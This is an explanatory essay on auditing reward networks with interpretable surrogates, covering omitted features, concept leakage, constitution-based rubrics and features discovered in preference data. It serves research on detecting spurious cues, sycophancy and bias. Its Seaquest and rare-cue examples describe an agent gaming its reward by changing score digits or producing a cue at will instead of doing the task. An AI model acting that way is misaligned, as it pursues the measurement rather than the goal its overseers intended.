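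Many surrogates of language models fit badly enough to raise suspicion. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes regressions that predict language models' overall verdicts on answers from the same models' scores for each listed criterion. The R² ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, even when the regression allowed for curves and interactions. A low R² is a sign that the criteria leave something out or that the regression has the wrong form.

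### A missing feature can make a sound model look faulty

The same arithmetic can produce a false alarm. Suppose the omitted feature z is legitimate and the listed feature x is the suspected spurious one. If the network ignores x, a is 0, but the surrogate still gives x a weight of bρ.

This possibility is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) treats this as a typical mistake, because when variables are correlated, an explanation model often uses different variables from the original model.

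Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire variables, many of which are missing from the public data, including all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. If age correlates with the missing answers, a surrogate will use age to make up for them and misstate how the score depends on age. Rudin and colleagues instead looked at the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with the least risky records. This lower edge falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50, although according to the official documentation it should be a straight line. After subtracting this curve, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't. Only the company could check their assumptions.

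Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, did find a larger effect of race in their surrogate of COMPAS than actual reoffending would justify. But none of their surrogates predicted the scores well. Predictions were typically off by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, even with a random forest, a far more flexible model. They suspected that important features were missing. Neither analysis settles whether COMPAS uses race.

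Surrogates did much better where the feature list was complete. Tan and colleagues fitted one to a known formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. Given 40 candidate features, the surrogate recovered the three correct weights (3, 1 and 1) and gave the other features zero weight. They also supplied 16 features to a surrogate of a Chicago police score, which the police said used only eight of them. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, even though those features helped predict the real outcomes.

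### Listing the cue beside the concept

Tan and colleagues therefore include features such as race and gender on purpose, because leaving one out spreads its effect over the features correlated with it. In the Seaquest illustration, if the surrogate includes both events, least squares recovers the weights 0.2 and 0.8 even at a correlation of 0.95, provided that the network is a weighted sum and the auditor measures both events exactly.

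Real networks also respond to other things, which act as noise in the fit. If the two features have correlation ρ, the uncertainty in each weight is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95 this factor is 3.2, so the auditor needs about ten times as many examples for the same precision. The fit still estimates the sum of the two weights well, because in most frames both events happen or neither does. But separating the two weights depends on the few frames in which only one event happens.

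A surrogate can split the weight wrongly between two features and lose very little fidelity. One with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has an R² of 0.99. One that reverses the true weights, with 0.8 on destroyed enemies and 0.2 on the display, still has an R² of 0.96. Reporting the whole range of weights that fit about equally well would be safer. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) takes this approach to the COMPAS scores by studying the credit that features receive across all reasonable models. In the Seaquest illustration, every weighted sum with an R² of at least 0.96 gives the display a positive weight, between about 0.16 and 1.44. The weight on destroyed enemies runs from −0.44 to 0.84, so even its sign is uncertain. An auditor would suspect the display after seeing both ranges, but might not after seeing a single fitted surrogate.

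Errors in measuring the cue are more dangerous than noise in the output, because more data does not remove them. Suppose the auditor's record of "score digits change" correlates at 0.9 with the truth, and the record of destroyed enemies is exact. The fitted weights become 0.74 on destroyed enemies and 0.26 on the display. The surrogate lists the cue and has an R² of 0.96, but it makes a network that mostly rewards the display look as if it mostly rewards good play. Length should not have this problem, because word counts are exact, but labels for qualities such as confidence or politeness will contain mistakes. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, cite an estimate that 12% of the animal images in a standard ImageNet test collection are mislabeled, and expect labels for individual concepts to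 be worse.

Auditors often prefer sparse surrogates, which are fitted with a penalty on extra features and so may keep only one of two correlated features. With exact measurements, a surrogate limited to one feature would keep the display (R² of 0.996, against 0.94 for "enemy destroyed") and expose the fault. With the noisy record of the display, it would keep "enemy destroyed" instead (0.94 against 0.81). If the true weights were 0.8 on destroyed enemies and 0.2 on the display, it would drop the display even with exact measurements, and the rule would omit a feature the network really relies on. When two features are about equally useful, which one is kept depends on chance differences in the sample.

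Language models that score answers produce correlated features of this kind. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) statistically analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same underlying factor. Correlations are lower among the five criteria in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026). They range from 0.45 to 0.74, and a correlation of 0.74 increases the uncertainty in each weight by only about half.

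### When the concept score itself carries the cue

So far x has meant the concept itself. In practice, an auditor often trains a second network to score each concept, and that score may contain information about things other than the concept. Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, networks that first score named concepts and then make their prediction from those scores.

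Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on images containing no fours or fives to output the probability that a digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. The correct answer to both was therefore always "no", which doesn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two probabilities, distinguished odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities vary slightly with how much each image resembles a four or a five, and this variation carries information about which digit it shows.

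Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts and asked whether at least two were true. The correct values of two concepts determine the answer only when they agree. A network given those two values had an AUC of 0.875. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. When the researchers trained the concept scores and the final prediction together, the AUC rose to 0.999 with only two scores. Each score contained information about the third concept, and the final stage was a misleading guide to how important the named concepts were.

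Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, likewise name an incomplete concept list as a cause of leakage. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no listed feature covers that, so training may encode information about the spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

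Correlated training data can have a similar effect even without pressure from the final prediction. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs and found that hiding the relevant body part changed a concept's score hardly more than hiding an irrelevant one. A network could still predict tail colour with the tail hidden, presumably from the head and body. They treat this as a separate problem from leakage, but the consequence is much the same for an auditor. They also proved that if other concepts predict a concept well enough, a detector for it can be accurate without using the concept itself.

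In Seaquest, a detector trained on ordinary recordings to recognise "enemy destroyed" might learn to rely on the score display. If the auditor used the detector's output as x, the surrogate could fit almost perfectly and attribute the reward to destroyed enemies. This is worse than omitting the display and using an accurate record of destroyed enemies. Editing the display would leave that record unchanged, so the surrogate's error would become visible. But the detector's output would change along with the network's, so the surrogate would still fit.

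High accuracy does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes predicting the final label once from the true concept labels and once from the learned scores, then checking whether the scores do better. An auditor could do the same with a surrogate, and it would suggest a leak if the learned scores gave a higher R² than careful hand labels. Parisini and colleagues separately measure how much extra information a score carries about the final label and about other concepts. Low values on such measures also need careful interpretation, because the design with almost no leakage in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) predicted its label directly from the image and so did not have to pass information through the concepts.

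Hand labels can also carry extra information. HelpSteer2 raters were instructed to check facts when labeling "correctness", but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between this label and overall helpfulness in a sample of 90 responses. The correlation alone cannot show whether correct answers simply are the helpful ones or whether raters' general impression influenced their fact-checking.

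Leakage is a particular concern for reward models that use concepts from the start. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) compute the reward as a weighted sum of ten concept scores, including correctness, verbosity and honesty, and train the scores and the preference predictions together. Researchers first noticed leakage in this kind of joint training. Laguna and colleagues report how accurately the model predicts concepts and preferences, but a leaky model could also have high accuracy on both.

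*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy. With suitable training, a leaky model can still respond properly when people correct its concepts. This is a good argument for someone building a predictor, but an auditor wants the surrogate to fit badly when the list lacks something important, and leakage removes that warning. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about spurious cues are legitimate but regards such cues as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer the worries.

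### Is accuracy on the data enough?

A surrogate that accurately predicts the network's outputs on realistic data can forecast outputs on more data of the same kind, whichever features it uses. If enemies and score digits keep their correlation of 0.95, a one-unit rise in "enemy destroyed" does go with a 0.96 rise in reward. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and the surrogate is accurate as a summary.

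But an auditor of a reward network needs to know what an agent will gain by changing its behaviour. In the illustration, destroying more enemies without affecting the display raises the reward by 0.2 per unit, while the surrogate predicts 0.96. Changing the digits without destroying anything raises it by 0.8, while the surrogate predicts no gain. An agent that learns to do this during training produces data in which the correlation between destroyed enemies and the display no longer holds.

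Experiments on other kinds of simplified model also count against the objection. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets and then simplified part of their internal calculations, as described in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. One simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but differed considerably on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. Another did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, so a simplification can hide a model's failures as well as its successes. The experiments support the point only by analogy, because they simplified the networks' internals rather than fitting rules to named features.

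Accuracy would be much stronger evidence if the auditor measured it on frames where enemies and score digits varied independently. On those frames, the surrogate fitted at a correlation of 0.95 would have an R² of about −0.8.

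## Choosing the features: analysts' lists, rubrics and discovered features

Auditors choose a surrogate's features before fitting it, and the surrogate can't show a cue that none of those features can express. Auditors can write the list of features themselves, take it from a rubric (a set of written grading criteria), or use software to find features in the data.

### When nobody suspects the cue

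Explanation methods are better at confirming that a model uses a suspected spurious feature than at revealing one nobody suspected. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) showed this with image classifiers and planted cues. In the paper's example, an engineer receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

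Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of those images moved to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved, whichever cue was added.

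They then tried three kinds of explanation on both types of network. Feature attribution marks the pixels that most affect the output. Concept activation measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user defined. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the attribution maps for faulty networks had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the correct map, which marks only the tag. The maps for sound networks, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave noticeably different maps for faulty and sound networks, but that would not help the engineer, who has no sound network for comparison.

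The concept-activation result most closely resembles the problem with surrogates. When the list of concepts included the tag or the stripes, the method exposed the networks' reliance on them, but it missed the blur even when the blur was listed. When the list contained only clinical concepts, the scores for faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. Training-point ranking also depended on a hint from the user, who had to pick an image containing the cue.

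Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the faulty network:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
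| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations lowered people's confidence, but the median fell below the midpoint only among those who knew what to look for and saw concept scores. Training-point ranking also produced a median of 3 for the sound network, so the drop under that method may reflect general doubt.

These methods are old, and none is a surrogate of a reward network. Newer methods, including two described below, search for candidate cues instead of requiring the user to name one.

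### Lists written by analysts

The concept-bottleneck reward model of Laguna and colleagues uses ten concepts that analysts chose in advance: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by judging which of two answers did better on each concept.

A bias towards long answers could show up under verbosity. But the list has no entry for agreement with the user, a confident tone or the style of a particular language model, so reliance on any of these would have to show up under a related concept, such as helpfulness. Correctness, truthfulness and honesty overlap, so their separate weights are hard to estimate.

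A second network reads the prompt and outputs ten weights, so verbosity could matter a lot for some prompts and not at all for others. An auditor would have to examine the weights over many prompts, because averaging them could hide a bias confined to one kind of question.

Laguna and colleagues mainly studied which concept labels to collect. When they chose the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty, its concept scores became accurate sooner than when they chose labels at random, but its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. Accuracy on preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether the concept scores are right. They did not plant a spurious cue, so it is unknown whether the model's weights would expose one.

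In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), a prompted language model scores each feature, and a logistic regression then combines the scores into a preference. Keeping these stages separate should reduce the leakage that comes from training them together, although the scoring model's general impression of an answer can still affect every score.

Go and colleagues choose features that people believe underlie human judgements, which gives a developer control over what the preference model can learn. This is a weakness in an audit, because a spurious cue is usually something nobody believes should matter, so the auditor has to add suspected cues deliberately.

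### A rubric drawn from a constitution

A longer list helps, and a published statement of how a model should behave can supply one. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the grader.

They wanted each item to cover one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it, so they scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, and did the same for liberal and conservative arguments. This suits a weighted sum, because a single weight on a single scale cannot represent a preference for the middle.

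The first version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as praise, so an auditor using it could mistake deserved praise for sycophancy. In the revised version, the model answers the prompt again with the user's opinion removed, and a grader scores how much closer the original answer is to what the user wanted to hear.

Gaebler and colleagues left deliberate underperformance off their list because a grader cannot recognise it in a single answer without knowing what the model can do. They also reduced the 329 items to 89, keeping those whose scores varied enough in at least one of their four tasks, along with any they wanted to adjust. The threshold for variation was about 0.47 bits of entropy, the same as for a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of answers.

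An item that applied to 2% of answers would have an entropy of only 0.14 bits and would be dropped. Dropping such items is sensible when each one costs money to grade, but it would also remove a rare cue with a large effect, such as the goblins in OpenAI's chatbots.

The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores:

reward = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + β₈₉ × score₈₉

Gaebler and colleagues collected preferences by giving a language model the whole constitution and several answers to a prompt. The model picked the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. The fit assumes that the chance of an answer being picked is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over the answers not yet picked. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. They did this for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using 800 rankings for each, and each model graded and ranked the answers itself.

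The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on it was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because sycophancy had its own item, anyone reading Gemma's fitted weights could see the problem.

The sign is only suggestive, because a weight fitted alongside 88 others can absorb the effects of correlated items. A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the item measures what it should. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty on sycophancy and retrained the models on the answers with the highest reward. The models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it. The researchers trained on poems and mathematical solutions, and the effect carried over to arguments.

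### A bias that the rubric could not express

Gaebler and colleagues also planted a gender bias. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Only the names and pronouns in the description varied. The researchers then flipped preferences that went against the stereotype, raising the probability of each flip in steps from 0 to 1. Before any flipping, 52 to 58% of the preferences matched the stereotype, and at a probability of 1 all of them did.

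They trained five neural reward models and the rubric reward on these preferences, then trained language models on the answers each one selected. As the planted bias increased, the language models trained with neural rewards gave more stereotyped job advice, while the advice from those trained with rubric rewards hardly changed. The same pattern appeared when the models recommended films, which were not part of the training.

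The rubric's discrimination item measures how much a person's demographic details change the advice, but not which group benefits. A weight on it can therefore penalise unequal treatment in general, but cannot favour stereotyped advice over advice that reverses the stereotype. Restricting the signs of the weights made little difference, so the protection seems to come from the choice of features.

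The comparison was slightly uneven because the neural models trained only on 400 biased pairs, while the rubric reward used 200 biased pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) further supports the mechanism. Isley and colleagues replaced opaque text features with scores on expert criteria in models trained on past human evaluations, such as hiring decisions. Disparities between groups fell, and measures of the quality of the people selected improved.

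This limitation is useful in a reward for training, because a reward model cannot learn a bias that its features do not express. It is a serious fault if an auditor uses the same rubric to explain one of the biased neural reward models. Suppose such a network gives 1 to stereotyped advice and 0 to other advice, and the language model recommends "dental hygienist" when it doesn't know the person's name or gender. The discrimination item then gives "dental hygienist" 0 and any other advice, say, 3.

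| Person | Advice | Network's reward | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley | dental hygienist | 1 | 0 |
| Ashley | electrician | 0 | 3 |
| Michael | dental hygienist | 0 | 0 |
| Michael | electrician | 1 | 3 |

The rewarded answers and the others both have an average discrimination score of 1.5, so least squares gives the item a weight of zero. An auditor could easily conclude that discrimination does not affect the network's rewards, although the network rewards only advice that fits stereotypes. A directional feature, "the advice matches the stereotype for this person's gender", would explain these rewards perfectly.

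The R² on these four answers is also zero, so anyone who calculates it for hiring alone would clearly see the failure. But hiring made up only a quarter of the rankings in Gaebler and colleagues' data, and a good fit on the rest could hide the failure in the overall R².

The claim that the rubric would miss the bias in a neural reward model is an inference, because Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric to preference labels and never to a network's outputs. They also compared how the rubric reward and existing neural reward models ranked the same answers. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on the other tasks, which included hiring. The comparison used existing networks rather than ones with the planted bias, so it does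 not show whether the rubric would miss that bias in a network.

### Features discovered in preference data

Software can find features that neither an analyst nor a constitution would suggest. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that finds them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to reproduce its input from a short list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Because so few are active for each input, each feature tends to represent one recognisable thing.

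WIMHF converts each of the two answers in a comparison into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. It subtracts one list from the other and trains the autoencoder to reproduce the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. The features therefore describe how the two answers differ, and each feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

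The features start out unnamed. To name one, a language model reads five pairs of answers for which the feature has large values and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the name if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. They call this correlation "fidelity", but it measures how well a name fits a feature, not how well a surrogate fits a network. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed, and the mean correlation was 0.33, which is modest even allowing for the coarse judgements.

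Finally, a logistic regression predicts which answer people preferred, holding the difference in length constant. Some of the results would have been hard to guess. On Community Alignment, a dataset of value-laden conversations, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators probably weren't objecting to sustainability itself, since three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these preferences could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

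On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. To test whether reward models learn this preference, Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. A model retrained after the flips scored 46.2% and did no worse on the other questions. This is good evidence that the feature matters to real reward models, and few surrogate studies include this check.

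They also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose general principles that explain people's choices. Of 50 WIMHF features, 43 significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles were broader and did not include LMArena users' dislike of refusals.

### What the missing third may contain

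Movva and colleagues used AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, to measure how well the features predict people's choices. They compared the features with a linear classifier that uses all 1,536 numbers and with a reward model trained on the same preferences.

| Dataset | Discovered features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
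| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, a third of the predictive signal is missing. About two-thirds of that loss occurs between the reward model and the full embeddings, before the autoencoder extracts any features. Extracting more features from the same embeddings would therefore recover less than half of the loss, at least with a linear fit.

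Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from whether an answer is correct for its prompt, which embeddings represent poorly. WIMHF also uses only the answers. Adding interactions between prompt and answer raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model.

Sycophancy is also a relation between prompt and answer, so this gap could contain a serious spurious cue as well as legitimate judgements of correctness, and the AUC figures do not separate the two.

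Rare cues may also be missing from the list, even though they would hardly affect the average. When Movva and colleagues raised the number of features from 32 to 128, the AUC did not improve, but the number of distinct, well-named features for Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. An auditor looking for oddities is probably better off with the longer list, even though it is more repetitive.

WIMHF was fitted to people's choices, so the shares in the table are not fidelity scores. Two models can predict those choices equally well while disagreeing about many individual pairs. The 93% for LMArena therefore doesn't mean that the features explain 93% of what the reward model does. To measure that, an auditor would have to refit the same features to the reward model's own outputs.

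### When the name of a feature is wrong

A reward model can also use discovered features directly. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the internal activity of a Llama 3 language model, attached it halfway through the network and discarded the later layers. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features. The weights describe the reward exactly because there is no separate surrogate. However, GPT-4o wrote the feature names that people read, based on texts that activate each feature.

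One feature with a positive weight is labelled "Calculations and programming". Of the three example texts that Zhang and colleagues print for it, two end with a boxed final answer and the third is a closing remark about the benefits of a piece of code. The feature might respond to technical content or to answers that look finished. Three examples are too few to tell which, and only the second would suggest a spurious feature.

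In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in their own results. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning from a reinforcement-learning run, then trained an autoencoder on a language model's activity as it read them. A selected subset of the 16,384 features separated the two groups cleanly, but that didn't establish that they were features of good reasoning.

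A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts, against 69% of the others. A classifier that used only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section had an AUC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between splits of the data. A classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.84. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that their features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete.

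Completeness may well deserve some reward, so this cue isn't necessarily spurious, but calling it "reasoning" could mislead. The study examined features of a language model rather than a reward network, but its control is easy to copy. Before accepting an impressive name for a feature, an auditor should check whether a few countable properties predict the reward about as well as the feature does.

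### Cues written as code

Defining features as short computer programs avoids some of the trouble with names. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read unlabelled examples and propose surface patterns, such as "the answer has more than ten list items" or "the text contains an apology". Each pattern is written as an expression that is true or false for any text. The software runs every expression on the whole dataset and keeps those that predict the label in both halves of the data. Because the expression that describes a feature also computes its values, the description always matches the values.

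For text classifiers, a further stage edits the pattern out of some inputs and checks whether the network's output changes. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the check confirmed nine of ten patterns for the network BERT and six for RoBERTa. Neither network used the pattern that combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of one label by ten.

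Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the preferred and rejected answers in RewardBench 2 for patterns, without testing any reward model. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were very strongly associated with one of the two groups of answers. Length and formatting dominated in the questions about staying on topic, and markdown headings mattered in the questions about facts. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

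Ravuru and Srivastava accept that the last result is ambiguous, because the data may contain no surface cue or one that their expressions cannot capture. They say the method cannot capture topic, style and other cues that depend on meaning. It can also miss simple cues. In a dataset of online comments with labels for eight demographic identities, the search recovered six and missed "male" and "female".

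### Which source to use

The best source of features depends on what the auditor already suspects. The table shows how the limits described above apply to six cues. Most entries are inferences because nobody has tried all four sources on the same network.

| Cue | Analyst's list | Constitution rubric | Features from answer embeddings | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Yes, by counting words | Only if an item covers it | Yes, or as a separate control | Yes |
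| Agreement with the user | Yes, if someone lists it | Yes, by removing the opinion and asking again | Poorly, without the prompt | Only for stock phrases |
| Stereotyped job advice | Yes, if the feature has a direction | No | Poorly, without the prompt | With lists of names and jobs |
| Mentions of sustainability | Unlikely to be listed | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, by keyword |
| A rare word such as "goblin" | Unlikely to be listed | No, since rare items drop out | Probably too rare | Yes, if the search proposes it |
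| A particular model's style | Hard to define | Unlikely | Perhaps | No |

An auditor who suspects a specific feature should define it by hand, give it a direction and measure it as exactly as possible. This also takes the least computation. Counting words, for example, takes almost none, while Gaebler and colleagues needed about 2.35 million separate grades for Gemma alone.

A rubric is the better choice for checking a reward network against a developer's published promises, because it covers many behaviours that an analyst would forget. It still needs extra items for cues that the developer had no reason to mention, such as formatting or whether an answer looks finished.

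If nobody suspects a particular spurious feature, the auditor should first search the preference data for candidates, ideally with both an autoencoder and code, because they miss different features. The auditor can then include these candidates alongside the legitimate concepts in a surrogate fitted to the network's own outputs. For cues that depend on the prompt, someone will probably have to write the features by hand.

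An auditor can test a list of features, whatever its source, before fitting a surrogate. The auditor compares pairs of inputs that differ only in one possible cue, such as the same job advice given to Ashley and to Michael. If every feature has the same value for both inputs, no surrogate built on that list can predict different rewards for them, however flexible its form.

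## Choosing the surrogate's form and reading it

A cue on the auditor's list can still be missing from the surrogate, because a surrogate small enough to read can't include everything the network responds to. The auditor has to choose the surrogate's form, usually a tree or a weighted sum, and set its maximum size.

### How a regression tree works

A regression tree predicts a number by putting an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. To fit one to a reward network, the auditor collects inputs, computes the concept features for each one and records the network's output. The fitting program then tries every combination of feature and threshold as a test, such as "distance to goal below 5". Each test divides the inputs into two groups, and the program predicts the mean output of each group. It keeps the test that most reduces the sum of squared residuals, then repeats the search within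 each group. A group that the program leaves undivided is a leaf, and every input in it gets the same predicted reward.

The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can predict at most eight different rewards. Many programs grow a large tree and then prune it by removing tests, keeping the version with the lowest value of

sum of squared residuals + α × number of leaves

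where a higher α gives a smaller tree. A test has to remove enough squared error to justify its extra leaf. That amount depends on how many inputs the test affects as well as on how much their rewards differ. Pruning is meant to remove small differences, but it also removes large differences that affect few inputs.

The search also chooses each test only by how much that test alone reduces the error. Suppose the auditor lists the person's gender and the recommended job as separate features for the network that gave 1 to job advice matching a gender stereotype and 0 to other advice. Dividing the four answers by either feature gives two groups, each with a mean reward of 0.5. Neither test reduces the error, so a program that stops when it finds no improvement returns a single leaf, although a tree of depth 2 would fit perfectly.

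### A rare cue with the highest rewards

Suppose a network computes

r = c + 3·z

where c is a legitimate concept, worth +1 in half of all states and −1 in the other half. The cue z is 1 in 0.5% of states and 0 in the rest. It is independent of c, so only its rarity can hide it. The concept contributes 1 to the variance of the reward, and the cue contributes 9 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.045. In 10,000 states, 50 of which contain the cue, the possible trees are:

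| Tests in the tree | Leaves | Sum of squared residuals | R² | Highest predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,448 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Concept | 2 | 448 | 0.957 | 1.015 |
| Concept, then cue where the concept is good | 3 | 224 | 0.979 | 4 |
| Concept, then cue in both groups | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The one-test tree has an R² of about 0.96 and omits the cue. It predicts a reward of about 1 for the best states. But the network gives 4 to a state with the cue and a good concept value, and 2 to a state with the cue and a bad one, so every state with the cue outranks every state without it. An agent that could produce the cue at will would do so constantly, even if that made the concept value worse.

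Each of the two tests on the cue removes only about 2% of the original squared error, so a pruning rule that requires at least 3% from every test would remove both. Harmless features can also take the cue's place in the tree. A feature that adds 0.22 to the reward in half of all states and subtracts 0.22 in the other half would remove slightly more error than the cue, so the tree would test that feature next, although switching it changes the reward by only 0.44.

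One remedy is to draw half the sample from the 1% of states with the highest network outputs. States with the cue then make up about a quarter of the sample, and the surrogate's first test is for the cue. Another is to use a weighted sum as the surrogate. When fitted to the original 10,000 states, it recovers weights of 1 and 3 exactly, with the largest weight on the cue, because a feature's weight does not shrink when the feature is rare.

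A weighted sum can also miss a feature that the network relies on. Suppose a network gives a reward of 1 to any state in which a pole leans less than 12 degrees from upright and 0 to the rest. If the pole leans left as often as right, least squares gives the angle a weight of zero, while a tree reproduces the rule with two tests. Both forms take little time to fit, so an auditor should try both and look closely at any feature that is prominent in one and missing from the other.

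### Do agreeing importance rankings rule out a missing feature?

Instead of reading a whole tree, an auditor may rank the features by importance, as Russell and Santos did in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). They tested whether the rankings for single states agreed with those for all states. Michaud and colleagues report that Russell and Santos produced these rankings by combining Gini importance and LIME.

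Gini importance measures how much a feature contributes across the whole tree. In a regression tree, the equivalent adds up the squared error removed by all the tests on that feature. In the four-leaf tree above, the concept accounts for 96% of the total and the cue for 4%.

LIME explains one output at a time. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes how LIME makes altered copies of an input, obtains the model's output for each and gives more weight to copies close to the original. LIME then fits a simple model to these outputs, with a penalty on complexity. According to the same paper, small changes in the copies or the sampling can change the explanation considerably.

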